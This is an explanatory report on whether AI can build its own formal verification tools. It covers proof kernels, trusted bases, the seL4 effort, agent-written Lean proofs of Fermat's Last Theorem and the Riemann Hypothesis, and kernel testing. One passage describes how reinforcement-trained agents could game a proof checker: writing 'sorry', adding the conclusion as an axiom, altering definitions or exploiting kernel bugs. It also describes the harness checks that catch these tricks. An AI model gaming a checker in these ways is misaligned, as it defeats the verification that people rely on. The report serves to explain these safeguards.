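# Can AI Build Its Own Formal Verification Tools?

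## What a verification system consists of and what building one alone would mean

Formal verification means proving that a program, a hardware design or a mathematical theorem satisfies a precise statement, with a machine checking every step. A proof covers all of a program's possible inputs, whereas testing only checks the results for some of them. Alan Turing pointed out in 1949 that programs need proofs, and Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned this idea into a method in the late 1960s, as Barendregt and Wiedijk recount in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*.

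Proof assistants, the software in which people write and check such proofs, date from the same period. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who verifies compilers, traces their development from Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath (1967) through Robin Milner's LCF to Coq (1984, now called Rocq), Isabelle (1986) and, more recently, Lean. People designed all of them. AI systems now write long proofs with these tools. The same essay describes an agent that produced 7,800 lines of Rocq in about four days. Whether an AI could also build the tools is a separate question, and the answer may differ for each part of a verification system.

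### One small function, from program to verdict

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers.

```
max(a, b):
    if a >= b then return a
    else return b
```

The specification is the precise statement of what one wants to prove. If r is the number the function returns, the specification has three clauses: r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and either r = a or r = b. Without the last clause, a function that returned |a| + |b| would also meet the specification, since that sum is never smaller than either number.

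Next, the symbols in the program need a mathematical meaning, which logicians call the semantics of the language. Suppose a programmer had written the test as "a − b ≥ 0". This is equivalent for ordinary whole numbers, but not for 32-bit integers. If a is two billion and b is minus two billion, the difference is too large to store. On most processors it wraps round to a negative number, so the function returns the smaller input. A proof that used the semantics of ordinary whole numbers would not reveal this error.

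A program verifier takes the program, its semantics and its specification and turns them into proof conditions, which are plain logical formulas with no program left in them. This function has two paths, so there are two conditions:

- If a ≥ b, then a ≥ a, and a ≥ b, and (a = a or a = b).
- If a ≥ b is false, then b ≥ a, and b ≥ b, and (b = a or b = b).

If both hold for every a and b, the function meets its specification.

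One way to settle them is to use an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether a formula about numbers and similar objects can be true. The verifier gives the solver the negation of each condition. For the second condition, the solver searches for a pair of numbers that makes "a ≥ b" false and also breaks one of the three conclusions. Only b ≥ a could fail, and that would require both a < b and b < a. No such pair exists, so the condition holds. If the programmer had swapped the two return statements, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0. Some solvers also produce a proof certificate, a record that a simpler program can use to check the answer.

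The other way goes through a proof assistant. There the user writes tactics, commands such as "split into cases" or "apply this known fact", and each tactic constructs a piece of the proof. The known facts come from a library of definitions and theorems. For the second condition the finished proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Assume that a ≥ b is false.
2. Then b ≥ a, by the library theorem that of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other.
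3. Also b ≥ b, by another library theorem.
4. And b = b, because everything equals itself.
5. From step 4 it follows that b = a or b = b.
6. Steps 2, 3 and 5 together give the three conclusions joined by "and".
7. So if a ≥ b is false, the three conclusions hold.

The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, checks each of these steps against a fixed list of rules. The list is short enough that Barendregt and Wiedijk fit the rules of predicate logic into one small table, and steps 5, 6 and 7 each apply a single rule from it. If a faulty tactic had put "a = b" at step 4, the kernel would have rejected the proof because no rule would have yielded that line.

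The kernel's result applies to the function as written, under the chosen semantics. The kernel does not check the compiler that translates the function into machine instructions or the processor that executes them.

### Which parts need trust

An error in some of these parts does no lasting harm, because another part catches it. The other parts make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean.

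The division works because an algorithm can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, although no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. The search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily elaborate and unreliable, provided the final check is sound. Barendregt and Wiedijk credit de Bruijn with the idea that a program small enough for a logician to read can check a proof that fills megabytes. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if such a program can independently check its proofs. Someone who distrusts the system, its makers and the proof's author can then write their own checker and run the proof through it.

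Rocq and Lean both follow this design. According to the Rocq Prover manual, tactics build a "proof term" in a minimal core language, and the kernel verifies the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean lets users extract proof terms and verify them without trusting the rest of the system.

Isabelle descends from a different idea. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how Milner, short of computer memory in the 1970s, stopped storing proofs. In his design, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the rules of inference can produce a value of that type. Code outside the kernel can call these rules in any order but has no other way to make a theorem. A sceptic must therefore trust the kernel, since the basic design leaves no certificate to check elsewhere. Isabelle has since reduced this reliance on the kernel, because it can also export its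 proofs for a small independent checker.

| Part | Its job in the example | What can catch a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The three clauses about r | A careful reader |
| Semantics | The meaning of "if" and ">=" | Readers, and tests against the real language |
| Program verifier | Produces the two conditions | A proof that the conditions suffice, if someone supplies one |
| Solver | Finds no counterexample | A certificate checker, if the solver emits certificates |
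| Tactics | Construct the seven steps | The kernel |
| Library | Supplies facts about ≥ | The kernel for theorems, readers for definitions |
| Kernel | Accepts the seven steps | Readers, or a second kernel |
| Compiler and hardware | Run the function | Tests, or a separate proof |

The size of the trusted base depends on the design. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, uses proofs about machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The trusted base then consists of the logic, the safety property and the checker. The property must be trusted in every such design. Paulson warns that if the definitions and the theorem statement are wrong, the proofs mean nothing.

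### What a large proof cost before AI

The best-documented figures for the effort involved come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. ("Kernel" has a different meaning here, the software that runs with full control of the machine.) A team in Sydney completed its proof in Isabelle in 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, and that the proof has 200,000 lines. The first stage of the proof connected an abstract specification of the system's behaviour to a detailed executable design, and took eight person-years. The second connected that design to the C code, and took less than three.

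Published totals differ because they include different work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports 20.5 person-years for the proof and 2.2 for designing and programming the system, a total of 22.7. The project's web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, gives about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification. According to the same page, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C because it excluded the start-up code. Most later writers repeat a figure of about 20 person-years, which is for the proof alone.

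About nine of the 20.5 person-years, more than two-fifths, went into building frameworks, proof tools, automation, libraries and extensions to Isabelle. That figure excludes the work of writing Isabelle itself, which already existed. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new system would take six person-years if it reused these tools and was done by people who had done one before, so the tools account for only part of the saving.

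The work continued after 2009. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware were correct. A later proof, which took about two more person-years, connected the C code to the compiled binary, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. That proof relied on outside solvers, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, still lists the soundness of the verification tools among the assumptions. One new feature, a single-use permission to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. The proof had grown to a million lines by the time of the slides *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*.

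*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an AI system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, though people had already formulated those theorems and built the framework around them.

### Five grades of building

"AI builds its own verification tools" could describe very different achievements. The scale below is this report's own, not a standard in the field.

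1. The AI uses a tool that people supply. It proves in Lean, say, that max meets its specification.
2. The AI extends such a tool, for instance with a tactic that disposes of every routine goal about larger and smaller numbers.
3. The AI reimplements a tool from a published description, such as a fresh kernel for the logic that Rocq already checks.
4. The AI designs a new tool for a goal that people set. They ask for a verifier for a language that has none, and it works out the semantics and the architecture.
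5. The AI sees the need for a verification system, then builds it, maintains it and relies on its verdicts without human input.

The grades measure how many decisions pass from people to the AI, not how much code it writes. A kernel at grade 3 can be much shorter than a proof at grade 1, because kernels are designed to be small. Grade 5 also requires the AI to rely on the system it has built. It does not yet do so if people rerun every result through Rocq before anyone acts on it.

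*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), an example of grade 2, describes tools that sit between AI agents and Rocq or Lean and reduce the resources needed for proving. The tools were developed through an evolutionary process with AI, but they still relied on proof assistants built by people. The researchers recompiled every successful proof from scratch and audited its assumptions.

### Two meanings of "without human help"

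Building a verification system alone can mean that once people start the AI, no one corrects it, hints at the next step or chooses between its drafts. It can also mean that the AI uses nothing that people made, which rules out training on human text and using human-written compilers, test suites or reference tools to compare against.

The 7,800-line Rocq proof shows that an agent can do parts of the work without intervention and still rely heavily on what people have already built. The proof's author sometimes left the agent alone for hours and returned to finished lemmas. When it got stuck, the author explained the reasoning in plain English. The agent started with Rocq, its standard library, an existing compiler project and an earlier human proof of a related result, which it was told to imitate in the opening prompt.

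Fewer projects start without inherited material. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026), an agent starts with only the primitive rules of a formal system and has no library, collection of proofs, natural language or training problems. Whenever it finds a theorem, it trains on the steps that led there and may add the theorem to a growing library. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, some of which helped it and outside language models prove human-written problems. People still chose the formal system and wrote the learning algorithm.

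Taken literally, the second meaning is a standard that no human team has met either. The seL4 team used Isabelle, which was itself based on LCF. The two meanings are still worth distinguishing, because an AI that works unattended for a month may depend entirely on material that people made.

### The question and the supposed bottlenecks

Is there any part of a verification system that an AI could not build, up to grade 5, and if so, what would stop it? These are the main candidates:

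- Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI could never fully certify its own logic from within.
- A kernel with a soundness bug accepts proofs of false statements, and an AI that wrote both the kernel and the proofs might have no independent way to find out.
- Fast solvers and usable program verifiers embody decades of trial and error, much of which may never have reached a published description.
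- Someone has to decide what to prove, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty to move there once proofs become cheap.
- Language models learned to prove theorems from human proofs and human code, and might have got nowhere without them.
- Building and repairing a large system takes computing power and continuing work, and a colleague's verdict that Klein (2016) quotes in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* is "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever."

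## Writing proofs with tools that people built

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, and its harness is the software that runs the loop and limits what the model may do. An agent writes a proof much as a programmer repairs a program that will not compile, by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. People made nearly all the tools in the cases below, so most of this work is grade 1. By late 2026, however, grade 1 included a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

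### The loop on a small example

Suppose a program uses max to find the largest number in a list of whole numbers, none of them negative.

```
largest(L)          = go(0, L)
go(best, [])        = best
go(best, x :: rest) = go(max(best, x), rest)
```

Here [] is the empty list, and x :: rest is a list that starts with x. The function goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. One clause of its specification is that largest(L) ≥ y for every y in L. An agent might prove that clause as follows.

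1. It reads the goal and the definitions.
2. It searches the library for facts it expects to need, such as max(a, b) ≥ a and max(a, b) ≥ b.
3. It writes a first attempt by induction. That means proving the claim for the empty list, then assuming it for rest and deriving it for x :: rest.
4. It runs the checker, which accepts the empty list and stops at the other case. For a number y somewhere in rest, the error message amounts to this:

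```
known:  go(0, rest) ≥ y
goal:   go(max(0, x), rest) ≥ y
```

5. It reads the error. The assumption is about a walk that starts from 0, but after one step the walk starts from max(0, x), so the assumption does not apply.
6. It adds a missing lemma: for every starting number b, go(b, L) ≥ b, and go(b, L) ≥ y for every y in L. Induction now works, because the assumption covers every starting number, including max(b, x). So go(max(b, x), rest) is at least max(b, x), hence at least b and at least x, and it is also at least every y in rest. Setting b = 0 gives the original goal.
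7. In a longer proof, several agents divide the lemmas among themselves. Once one agent has stated a lemma precisely, a second can use it while a third looks for its proof.

The loop has a weak point at step 6. Suppose the agent had guessed that go(b, L) is always a member of L, which is false when b is larger than everything in the list. The checker would reject every attempted proof, but the agent couldn't tell from a rejection whether the lemma was false or the proof was bad. An agent can waste a lot of effort trying to prove a false lemma, so it helps to test the lemma on small cases first or have another agent look for a counterexample.

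### Why the verdict matters so much

A reliable checker makes it safe to guess. If an agent has a 2% chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the failures use up only computing time. If the checker is replaced by a reader who wrongly passes 1% of bad proofs, 100 attempts produce on average two good proofs and about one bad proof that the reader passes. Roughly a third of the accepted proofs are then wrong, and making more attempts does not improve that proportion.

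Longer proofs are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 30,000 lemmas had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about one in ten trillion. Nobody could rely on a proof of that size without a checker.

The checker's verdict can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to a reward more likely. For proofs, the reward can be 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it rejects it. This requires a statement to prove, but no known proof and no person to mark the attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it, so training needs problems the model can sometimes solve.

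Training also strengthens cheating if cheating earns the reward. In Lean, an agent can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or quietly change a definition. A harness therefore has to fix the statement in advance and list the axioms that the finished proof uses. An agent could also exploit a bug in the kernel. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, and he calls the apparent examples publicity stunts.

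### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to write a proof in Lean, which is funded until 2029. Agents running Anthropic's model Claude finished a Lean proof first, between 7 and 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

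The finished proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The final theorem depends on 29,511 intermediate theorems, and the files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Anthropic says that "dozens" of agents ran on a general-purpose internal model and produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1990s exposition of the proof, and had to formalize in Lean much of the modern number theory it assumes. The proof supposes that the equation has a solution, which could be used to construct an unusual elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation. Wiles's argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there must also be a modular form of a kind that does not exist, so the equation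 has no solution.

In the team's first attempts, the agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, explains that the agents duplicated one another's work because they had no shared record of dependencies. The team succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his group at Columbia University had designed, and used it with a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

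Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement as a "card" in a graph, linked to the cards whose statements its proof uses. An agent can pick an open card and prove it from statements that nobody has proved yet. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. It also gives each statement a description in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that only the platform changed between the failed attempts and the successful run. This is probably close to the truth, but the comparison was not controlled, because the successful run could use work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. A smaller trial also suggests that the platform helps. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions, working entirely through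 Prove2Me, took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

Excerpts from the agents' reasoning show the loop at full scale. On the ninth day, a file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors, and an agent traced them to the name Gamma, which Mathlib uses both for a function and for a family of groups. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before work on it began. On the last morning, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma, but before any agent had started on the proof, another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

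The agents' time estimates were often far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had estimated would take "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form.

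### What people contributed, and how they rechecked the result

People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and, according to Anthropic, no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. One instruction was to push Mazur's theorem "to be done soon". One excerpt starts from a human reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the proof had used, though the agents had finished that part about five hours earlier. Anyone can check the proof, but this account of how it was produced relies on Anthropic's word.

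The agents still relied heavily on existing work. They built on Lean and its main library, Mathlib. They took the opening reduction from the plan for Buzzard's project and adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization of a special case.

The theorem still needed checking after Prove2Me marked it as proved. The platform tests each card separately against the statements it relies on, so it can miss circular reasoning, where cards A and B rely on each other and both pass. One agent therefore told the team to call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

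The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a "sorry" or on any axiom beyond Lean's usual three. The project also proves Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so an odd intermediate definition cannot have weakened the conclusion.

Two outside tools then checked the proof. Comparator, from the Lean Focused Research Organization (the non-profit that develops Lean), confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference file and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in Rust, also accepted every declaration.

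Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the hundred or so lines it returned, and found that they defined a convenience tactic. The Next Web reports that he considers it extremely unlikely that the proof exploits a bug.

His assessment of the result has two sides. Mathematically it "adds nothing", since it follows the early literature and hardly anyone doubted Wiles. As a feat of formalization he called it extraordinary, and he told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". The second judgement needs some qualification. An assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run lists the obstacles to putting the files into Mathlib:

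- The famous theorems appear only in the restricted forms that this argument needs, whereas Mathlib wants general ones.
- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, because the agents proved each card in isolation.
- The published files have no comments, and their helper lemmas have machine-generated names.
- Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

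Others can cite the final theorem of such a proof, but extending the proof or maintaining it for a decade would be harder. Its size is no longer unique. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company has used agents to turn the Stacks Project, a large reference work centred on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

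The agents had a finished human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow, but a proof announced on 20 November 2026 strongly suggests that they can do more than translate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean library of about 17 million lines that proves the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In Mathlib's wording it covers every complex number s at which the function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, and apart from s = 1. For each of these the real part of s must be 1/2. (The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere, so the definition sets that point aside.)

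According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge began from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler setting. That argument uses a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to replace it and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in those parts. This is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he gives away much of the credit.

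He published no version for human readers because he considered it unreadable, so machines did the checking from the start. A day later, after checking four things, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

First, the statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Second, the library compiles, and dozens of people reproduced the same exported proof file. Third, the library proves that exact statement, which two independent tools checked by comparing its theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Fourth, the proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. These read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with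 them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks with Claude Code and kept a log. By the evening of 20 November, all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The official kernel was still checking the export then, but the next day's joint statement lists it among the checkers that had finished.

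The additional checkers mattered because Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, a version with a known bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the bug, which affected all stable versions up to that one and let a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem appear as checked. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann export, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. For the result to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to fail on the same file.

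The communities certified the theorem but not the whole announcement. Alpöge also claimed a generalized version for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The joint statement does not cover that version, though Sutherland's log includes it among the theorems that passed. A valid Lean file also does not establish who contributed what or explain why the theorem is true. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, welcomed the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

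In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann Hypothesis. Its president said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026). Mathematicians are also reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

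### Software, where the statement is part of the problem

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis says, even though no one has proved it. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so a proof shows only that the software meets the specification someone chose for it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gave an example in a talk in March 2026. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from the language C into Lean. The converted program passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. "This was not expected to be possible yet," wrote de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The exact theorem, which de Moura showed in a later talk, is a round trip:

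```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

It holds for every compression level and for all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about one gigabyte.

The theorem rules out lost or garbled data, the failure that users of a compression library have most reason to fear. It does not imply that the output is smaller than the input or that other programs can read it. The theorem would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Only the test suite checks size and compatibility, and only for the cases it contains. The theorem is about the new Lean program and does not verify the C code that most computers run.

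This is still a significant achievement, because the AI had to write a program and a proof that fit each other, and a single unhandled case would have broken the proof. But "proved correct" covers less here than in the Riemann case, where the theorem is exactly what people wanted to know.

### Where agents still fall short

The successes with Fermat, Riemann and zlib are results that people chose to announce. Benchmark results are less flattering because the problems are fixed in advance and failures count too. The AI system tested on theorems from seL4 failed to prove at least 22.4% of them. Those failures matter for an operating system because a single unproved lemma can leave the proof of the main theorem incomplete.

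That percentage is the result of one system with one budget, so it should not be treated as a permanent limit. The Fermat agents show how much a different harness can improve results. Unlike systems in most benchmarks, they could also restate a lemma that turned out to be false or awkward, and spend eleven days and billions of tokens on a single goal.

The agents' remaining errors in the Fermat run were mostly of kinds the checker cannot detect, such as a false intermediate statement, a time estimate that is off by weeks, or a lemma already proved in another file. The graph and the reviewing agents partly made up for this, as the human author did for the 7,800-line Rocq proof.

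### What the agents inherited and what they made

| Case | Inherited from people | Made with AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | Lean, Mathlib, 106 adapted files, a published proof, Prove2Me | Intermediate statements, new definitions, nearly all the proofs | 1, with some of 2 |
| Riemann | Lean, Mathlib and its statement of the hypothesis, Alpöge's approach | The crucial steps and a 17-million-line proof | 1 |
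| zlib | Lean, the C library, its test suite | A Lean version of the program and its correctness proof | 1 |

The Fermat run partly counts as grade 2 because a library is part of a verification system, and the agents extended theirs. Mathlib lacked several objects that Wiles's argument needs, such as modular curves and Hecke algebras, so the agents defined them and proved theorems about them, partly by adapting Imperial's files. The small convenience tactic that Buzzard found is also an extension. But the agents made these additions for one proof, and in its own assessment Claude recommends them to Mathlib only as a reference for new versions developed under human leadership.

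The Riemann proof is far more impressive as mathematics but scores no higher, because the scale counts decisions about tools. Its author needed only what Lean already offered. The kernel is a partial exception to the general pattern of inheriting tools, though the exception concerns how people checked the proof, not how it was written. One of the checkers they used, con-leche, was only months old. It grew out of an experiment that Breitner began in July 2026 by describing to Claude the checker he wanted.

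## Building a proof checker

People designed nearly all the kernels that the agents in the last section used to check their proofs. An AI cannot reach grade 5 while it depends on someone else's kernel.

### A complete checker in a few lines

In a logic whose only connective is →, read as "implies", proofs consist of three kinds of expression. A variable such as x stands for an assumption. "fun x : A => t" means "assume A, call that assumption x, and continue with the proof t". "f a" applies f, a proof of an implication, to a, a proof of its left-hand side.

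The checker keeps a list of the assumptions in force, here called known, and works out which statement a proof establishes.

```
infer(known, x)              = the statement listed for x
                               (REJECT if x is not listed)
infer(known, fun x : A => t) = A → infer(known + "x : A", t)
infer(known, f a)            = Q, if infer(known, f) has the form P → Q
                               and infer(known, a) is exactly P
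                               (otherwise REJECT)

check(proof, goal)           = ACCEPT if infer(nothing, proof) is exactly goal
                               (otherwise REJECT)
```

The three lines for infer are the rules for variables, abstraction and application. A → B can also mean the type of functions that turn an A into a B, and under that reading the same rules determine whether a small program uses its data correctly. This is why people who work on Lean also call a kernel a type checker.

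The first test is a valid proof that implications can be chained. The goal is (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)), and the proof is:

```
fun f : A → B => fun g : B → C => fun x : A => g (f x)
```

1. The abstraction rule applies three times, which adds f : A → B, g : B → C and x : A to the list.
2. In f x, the checker finds A → B for f and A for x, so f x proves B.
3. In g (f x), it finds B → C for g and B for f x, so the whole expression proves C.
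4. Each abstraction then puts its assumption in front of the result. This gives A → C, then (B → C) → (A → C), then the full goal.
5. The result matches the goal, and the checker accepts.

The second test is an invalid proof of (A → B) → (C → B). Suppose A is "it rains", B is "the street is wet" and C is "the sun shines". The goal then claims that if rain wets the street, so does sunshine. Someone offers this proof:

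```
fun f : A → B => fun c : C => f c
```

The list now contains f : A → B and c : C. The application rule requires a proof of A to the right of f, but c is a proof of C, so the checker rejects.

If the programmer had forgotten the comparison with P, the checker would have accepted this proof along with every valid one. Checkers therefore have to be tested on invalid proofs too, since valid proofs can't reveal this kind of mistake.

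### What a full kernel adds

Lean's kernel uses the same three rules in a more general form, plus many other features. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on good and bad proofs, has tests for each addition. Several of these tests are proofs of False that a checker accepts if it gets one detail wrong.

In Lean, types are objects too, so each type needs a type of its own. A type of all types that contained itself would lead to a contradiction, so Lean arranges types in numbered levels called universes. A level can be a formula containing variables, and the kernel must decide whether one formula can ever exceed another. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* explains a bad proof that relies on a comparison which becomes 1 ≤ 0 when both variables are 0. A checker that loses track of the "+1" in the comparison accepts it, which lets the proof turn True into False.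 Nanoda, the Rust kernel that later checked the Fermat proof, had this bug until its author fixed it.

Statements in Lean can also contain programs, and running them is called reduction. For example, (fun x => x + 1) 2 reduces to 2 + 1 and then to 3. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel can show they are the same using reduction and a few extra rules, such as one that treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The toy checker requires a statement to be exactly P, while Lean's kernel only requires it to be definitionally equal to P. This gives 2 + 2 = 4 a one-word proof, but it also makes speed a serious problem, because a short expression can unfold into a huge one. One test repeats a subexpression at every level of nesting, so a checker that does not store earlier results doubles its work with each level, taking about 2ⁿ steps for n levels.

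Users define most data through inductive types. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses this definition to derive a recursor, the rule that justifies proofs by induction and step-by-step calculation. An exported proof file also contains a copy of each recursor, and a well-designed kernel derives its own and compares the two. One test supplies a false recursor for the natural numbers. A checker that mistakenly compares the supplied recursor with itself finds no discrepancy and accepts a proof of False.

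Finally, kernels need fast arithmetic. The definition above represents one million as the successor function applied to zero a million times. A practical kernel instead stores the number in binary and multiplies the way other software does. The results must agree with the definition for every number, since a single disagreement would let someone prove a contradiction.

### Why the rest of a proof assistant is so much larger

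Even with these additions, a kernel is a modest program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing one as "not an afternoon project" but within reach of "citizen scientists". One kernel is written in Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, and takes up 61.6 kilobytes when deployed, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"*.

A kernel can be small because its input is fully explicit. Lean's library has a theorem that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, and its proof is the single word "rfl", which means both sides compute to the same thing. In the discussion thread of Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*, James Hanson reports that the exported version is 572 lines long. It includes the definitions the theorem depends on and spells out every expression node by node.

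Users don't want to write those 572 lines themselves, so a part of Lean called the elaborator translates what they type into full detail. It works out which kind of number n is, which of its many meanings "+" has here, and which arguments the user left out. Tactics search for proofs, and editor support shows the remaining goals after each keystroke. All these parts rely on guesses and conventions. Because the kernel checks the proofs they produce, developers can add the features that users keep asking for.

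The same imbalance appears when someone tries to rebuild a whole proof assistant. Yates's *Lean5* describes a theorem-proving system written from scratch in Rust that aims to be compatible with Lean 4. Its kernel already checks proofs, but full parity with Lean 4's parser, elaborator, tactics, editor support and compiler is still planned.

### Two designs for the kernel

The toy checker reads a finished proof. In the LCF style, which Isabelle uses, its three rules would instead become functions that return theorems.

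```
assume(A)         returns "A, assuming A"
discharge(A, th)  turns "B, assuming A and other things"
                  into "A → B, assuming the other things"
apply(th1, th2)   turns "P → Q" and "P" into "Q", and keeps
                  the assumptions of both
```

To prove that A → B and B → C together imply A → C, a program would call apply(assume(A → B), assume(A)) to get B. It would then pass that result to apply(assume(B → C), ...) to get C, and discharge the three assumptions one at a time. The bad proof would fail at apply(assume(A → B), assume(C)), because C is not A.

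Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, argues that this design saves memory. Since only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, the system doesn't need to keep the proof. An automatic procedure can take a million steps and leave only its conclusion in memory. Computers have far more memory now than when Milner had the idea, but the saving still matters. The Arena's export of Mathlib, with all its proofs written out, is a 5.9-gigabyte file.

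The drawback is that a sceptic has no stored proof to check elsewhere. They can only rerun the proof in the same system and must trust the programming language to protect the data type.

This difference matters more when an AI writes the kernel. A new kernel can be tested on stored proofs, and its results can be compared with those of established kernels on the same file. A pure LCF system would have no such file, so much of the surrounding system would have to be reproduced before a new kernel could check any existing proof. The LCF design probably takes less work for one careful team, but stored proofs are much safer when there are many unfamiliar programs, some of them written by AI.

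### How the Arena tests a kernel

Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 and reported in February that it had five checkers. By late November its table listed 36 builds, a few of them variants of one another, in languages including COBOL, Fortran, x86 assembly and the typesetting language TeX.

That round had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which the organizers accept either answer. The ranking considers wrongly accepted proofs first, then wrongly rejected ones, then the time taken to check Mathlib. A checker may decline a test whose features it does not support, and crashes and timeouts also count as declined. This rewards honesty about gaps, but a checker with no mistakes can still lack many features. The TeX kernel has made no mistakes, but it declined 17 of the invalid proofs and 50 of the valid ones.

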